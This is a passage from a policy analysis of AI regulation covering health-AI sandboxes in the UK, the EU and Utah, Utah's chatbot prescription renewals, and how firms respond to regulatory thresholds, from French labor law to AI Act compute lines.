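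One of the two products discussed was Nu, an AI health coach that the British company Numan offers as a wellness tool. Numan plans to let Nu explain users' blood test results. The other was TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and turns them into notes and letters. Its maker has self-certified it as a Class I device. As TORTUS connects more closely to patients' records, it could start to influence diagnosis and treatment, which would probably put it in a higher class. A series of small updates could change either product's legal status without a new launch to alert the regulator.

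The participants tried to say where the boundaries lay.

| Probably not a medical device | Possibly or probably a medical device |
|---|---|
| An app advises a healthy user to walk 10,000 steps | It gives the same advice to someone taking obesity medication |
| A chatbot tells a user, "You may have this disease" | It tells the user, "You have this disease" |
| A wellness coach gives general advice | The coach interprets the user's own blood test |

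The second row shows how hard this is. The workshop report also states that, for products used by the public, indicating a possible diagnosis may count as "direct diagnosis". A chatbot that says "may" could therefore satisfy the workshop's participants and still be a medical device. The participants also noted that current rules leave unclear whether telling users they are anemic, rather than low in iron, is a diagnosis. They wanted flowcharts, clearer terms and classification rules that depend on the risk of what the software tells people.

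To catch products drifting from their intended use, the participants suggested that makers monitor answers and customer reviews, and that clinicians report unexpected uses. They considered disclaimers too weak and preferred technical limits, such as blocking diagnostic answers in a wellness tool. But they recognized that blocked users may switch to a general chatbot without such limits, as some of Ash's former users did. They recommended that unregulated chatbots stop giving medical advice, but a sandbox cannot enforce that.

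The Airlock brings some products closer to a regulator. The MHRA has no routine role in supervising Nu while it remains a wellness tool, and no outside assessor approved TORTUS. Their makers volunteered to discuss changes they could have made quietly. But the workshop mostly documented uncertainty, and the MHRA still has to decide where to set the boundaries. The separate Airlock for mental-health AI has only just opened and has no results yet.

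### The EU's timetable

The AI Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox running, alone or jointly with other states, by August 2, 2027, a year later than the original deadline. A company that follows the agreed test plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does in the sandbox, although it remains liable for harm to others. A firm that cannot tell whether its system is high-risk therefore faces a much smaller penalty for an honest mistake there.

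The sandboxes may open too late for many of these firms. The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, begin only four months after the sandbox deadline. If a country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and ran six-month tests like the FCA's, its first participants would still be testing when the duties began. For makers of AI in regulated products, the duties begin a year after the deadline. Firms in countries that open sandboxes early will get official advice sooner, which could give them an advantage or make those countries more attractive.

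### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah's sandbox goes further than the European ones because the state waives laws for selected AI companies. In January 2026 it let Doctronic, a health technology company, use a chatbot to renew prescriptions. For $4, Utah residents can renew any of about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The chatbot asks about the patient's health and checks the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. It cannot write new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs.

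The state planned to loosen human control in stages. In each group of medicines, Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterward. The chatbot then handles requests alone and refers cases to a clinician only when its own rules require. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says that reviewers will also check a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions after the first 250.

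According to a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, clinicians still had to approve every renewal about three months after the launch. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. In analyses that Doctronic gave the office, none of the cases where the chatbot and the supervising doctors disagreed carried more than a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit. The office did not yet have good evidence that patients benefited.

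The program was still running in mid-November, but on a small scale. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post using data published by the Utah radio station KUER, reports that the chatbot completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewals requested from January through September. If only completed renewals count toward the 250, no more than two groups of medicines can have passed the first stage by the end of September. Doctronic, the chatbot's maker, says that it agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that nobody was harmed, but a few hundred renewals are too few to reveal rare drug interactions.

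Doctors have objected to how Utah supervises the program. The five members of its oversight board are AI specialists and none is a doctor, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the program from the news, and 11 of its members asked the state in March to halt it. Drug Topics (2026) reported another objection, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more blood pressure medicine and the chatbot cannot. In May, the *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the state's AI office examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records.

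Utah's waiver suspended a fairly clear rule, since state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. The uncertainty is over whether the FDA should regulate the chatbot as a device. Doctronic's executives treat it as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's AI office is therefore the main outside body checking the system. It receives regular data and can require changes, which is more oversight than a general health chatbot gets. But Doctronic already employed doctors who could have approved the renewals under the licensing board's supervision, so the program may replace stricter supervision with lighter supervision.

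By April 2026 Utah had signed a second prescription agreement, with Legion Health. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. Utah's waiver covers only people in Utah, so Doctronic can expand automated renewals only where another state changes its rules. Its first patients live in Utah because that state lifted a ban, so their location reflects how strict the rules are rather than how clear they are.

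## Would clearer categories end displacement, or give firms a line to stay under?

A sandbox clarifies the law only for the few firms it admits. Legislators could instead define the regulated categories precisely enough that every firm knows in advance which one its product falls into. But a precise definition also shows firms how much they would have to change a product to move it out of a category.

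The hypothetical launch in the theory section shows both effects. Complying earned the team 6, while relabeling earned 6.5 on average because the risk of a fine lowered its payoff from 8.5. If a new definition clearly excludes the relabeled product, that risk disappears and the team has much more reason to relabel. If the definition is broad enough to clearly include the relabeled product, the team complies and the product stays under supervision.

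### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by whether the law gets its content before people act or afterward, when a court judges what they did. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to follow and apply because each firm, and later each court, has to work out what the law requires. A rule is therefore usually better value when many firms face the same question, as the makers of wellness chatbots do.

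Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what it requires. This is the best argument for clear categories, because a small app maker that can't afford a lawyer might comply with a rule it can understand on its own.

Rules cover some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. Firms can make the second problem worse by shifting to harmful conduct that the rules miss. Kaplow separates a law's complexity from whether its content is set before or after people act. A detailed rule can leave fewer gaps than one based on a single number, but it takes more work to write and to read.

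### French firms with 49 employees

Some of the best measurements of how firms respond to a known line come from French labor law. In the years economists have studied, a firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council with a budget, create a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulged just below 50 employees and then dropped sharply. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

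They estimate that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labor, and that growing past the line was worthwhile only for firms that would reach about 59 employees. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The larger loss comes mainly from unemployment, because the duties raised labor costs at every firm above the line and French wages did not fall enough to compensate. Firms stopping at 49 account for little of either figure.

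Much of the clustering of firms at 49 employees may come from under-reporting. The tax records use the headcount that each employer declares. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated headcounts from social security records, which list individual jobs, and the peak at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% as their actual size approached 50. Firms faced practically no penalty for a false figure.

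Random errors in the rebuilt headcounts could also have smoothed away a real peak. But such errors should make firms appear to over-declare as often as under-declare, and Askenazy and colleagues found jumps only in under-declaring. They also found that the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the actual headcount did. Many firms had apparently passed 50 employees and avoided the duties.

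Garicano and colleagues also checked social security data. They found a weaker jump but similar costs, because their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50. The two teams therefore still disagree about how much the duties cost. A study of patents summarized by ITIF (2021), a US technology policy think tank, found that the rules stifled innovation among firms just below 50 employees, but it also relied on declared headcounts.

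### Compute and revenue lines in AI law

AI laws use similar thresholds for the most powerful models. Most of these thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Line | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic tier | 10²³ operations | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" tier | 10²⁵ operations | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
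| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework and incident reports |

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so the count probably misses some newer models.

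There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has deliberately kept a model or its revenue below one of these lines. CSIS's comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 reports no such case. The EU's line seems not to have deterred many developers, since roughly eighteen models are above it, although the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching the duties until August 2026.

A fall in training compute would not prove that a firm was avoiding a regulatory threshold. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and attributed this to the better returns OpenAI was getting from additional training of a smaller model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53, so that law is an unlikely reason.

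In France, a firm that would have had 52 employees gave up little by stopping at 49, but a firm with 500 could not sensibly do so. Likewise, a developer planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could cut its compute by about a tenth to stay under 10²⁶ and probably lose little performance. One planning 10²⁷ would have to give up nine-tenths, a much greater sacrifice than publishing a safety framework. Any gathering just below the threshold should therefore occur among second-tier developers, not the leaders. Researchers would need data on many more models, and much more precise compute figures, to detect it.

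Companies are even less likely to hold down their revenue, because they would have to turn away customers. SB 53 also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company cannot get under the revenue line by training its models in a small subsidiary. But a well-funded start-up can build a powerful model before it has many customers, and would then fall below the line without trying to.

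Activity can also move to exempt firms that have done nothing to avoid the law. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, both because they are exempt and because the exemption channels harmful activity to them. The move of American borrowers from banks to shadow banks is a close parallel. An AI developer below the line could attract customers whom larger developers refuse.

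### Lines that age

A compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow, because more ordinary models cross it as computing gets cheaper, and developers can build dangerous models below it as training methods improve. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave the second problem as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also covered cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Legislators later dropped that provision, and CSIS notes that developers could have avoided it by using another technique.

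The EU's line reflects the technology of 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the line. It had not committed to doing so, though a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026).

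The possibility that a numeric threshold will change brings back some of the uncertainty it is supposed to remove. A training run can take months, so a developer that plans one around today's threshold cannot be sure the same threshold will apply when the model is ready.

### Designs that try to reduce both doubt and avoidance

Lawmakers have several ways to make a line harder to exploit. Most reduce avoidance at the price of some doubt, or the reverse.

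| Design | Effect on doubt | Effect on avoidance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify products by actual use | A firm may not know its class until people use the product | Changing the label no longer helps | Firms have to monitor their users |
| Register claimed exemptions | Little | Authorities can see who claims to be exempt | Staff to check the claims |
| Let the regulator reclassify | More doubt near the line | Staying just below it is less safe | The regulator may judge badly |
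| Binding advance rulings | Removes it for firms that ask | The regulator sees the product, but the firm learns what to change | Expert staff and slower launches |
| Duties that rise in steps | More boundaries to interpret | Less to gain at each boundary | A more complicated law |

The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act takes two opposite approaches. Whether an AI system is a safety component depends on the purpose its provider gives it, which is clear but leaves room for relabeling. The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images also covers systems not intended to generate them, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers are expected to correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

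A provider cannot escape that ban with a disclaimer. But it has to judge what is "reasonable" and "foreseeable", and it may have to examine what users do, which reduces their privacy. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot see how people use them. The amendment therefore adjusts the expected corrections to how the developer released the system, and a court would have to interpret that adjustment too.

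If regulators applied the same approach to therapy, a general chatbot could count as a medical device because many people use it as a therapist. That would close the gap between Ash and ChatGPT, but it could also bring products such as search engines under device law.

The AI Act requires providers to register systems they claim are exempt from the high-risk class. This adds little work, since providers must write down their reasons anyway. But a register alone may not achieve much, as the French case shows. Firms declared their own size, and most of those that should have had a works council but declared 49 employees could expect no objection. Askenazy and colleagues could detect the false figures only because a separate record existed.

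The separate record of training compute could come from the companies that rent out computing power. SB 1047 would have required them to know their customers, but no law in force in California or New York does. Without such a record, regulators depend largely on the developer's own count. Regulators could also inspect a random sample of the software that companies claim is exempt, which would require engineers as well as lawyers.

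The AI Act lets the Commission treat a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that line. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists (text of the Act published by Prighter). Since August 2026, it has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that stops just short of the line therefore cannot count on avoiding systemic-risk classification.

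This deliberately uses the effect that Calfee and Craswell describe, in which a little doubt near a legal limit makes firms more cautious. But the doubt also affects developers that were never trying to avoid regulation. California legislators considered and dropped a slower version, in which the attorney general would have had to ask the legislature before the law could cover smaller developers. That version would have been more predictable, but too slow for a model that was already on sale.

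Whether discretion works well also depends on the regulator. In *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation*, Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues modeled regulators that can excuse individual polluters from a limit. Exemptions can improve welfare, and sometimes even reduce pollution, but only if the regulator is well informed, unconstrained and acting in the public interest. The Commission's power is to add duties rather than waive them, but it would need the same qualities to use that power well. It will usually know less about a model than the developer does, and it faces political pressure both to protect European firms and to restrain American ones.

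**Advance rulings.** For a fee, a US taxpayer can describe a planned transaction to the tax authority and get a private ruling, which generally binds the authority if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. A similar system for AI would turn a standard into a rule for one firm before it launches. Baker and Raskolnikov's theory suggests that firms would value this, and small developers would gain most if the fee were low.

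A ruling applies only to the product the firm described, and AI products change every few weeks. An AI health coach that starts to interpret blood tests would need a new ruling. Firms could also submit several versions to find the most capable one that escapes the duties. The regulator could limit these problems by publishing its reasoning and attaching conditions, such as a duty to report changes. But firms that expect an unfavorable ruling are the least likely to ask for one.

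The more firms save by staying below a line, the more reason they have to do so. Garicano and colleagues estimate that hiring a 50th employee immediately cost a French firm about 21% of one worker's average pay, and each further employee added 2.3%. If the duties that began at 50 employees had been spread across several sizes, firms would have had less reason to stop at any one of them. *Does Size Matter?*, a paper summarized by AcaWiki, also supports lighter duties for small firms, but because compliance has fixed costs that weigh more heavily on them, while the benefits of regulation grow with a firm's size.

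The EU has moved in this direction with a 2026 amendment that extends some of the AI Act's relief for small firms to slightly larger ones, so that a growing firm does not immediately face the rules for large enterprises. This makes the change more gradual but adds another threshold and another definition to check. Gradual steps are less necessary under SB 53, because most of what it requires is publication, and large developers already publish safety frameworks. Illinois's requirement for outside evaluation makes crossing the threshold more expensive, so a developer near it would have more reason to stay below.
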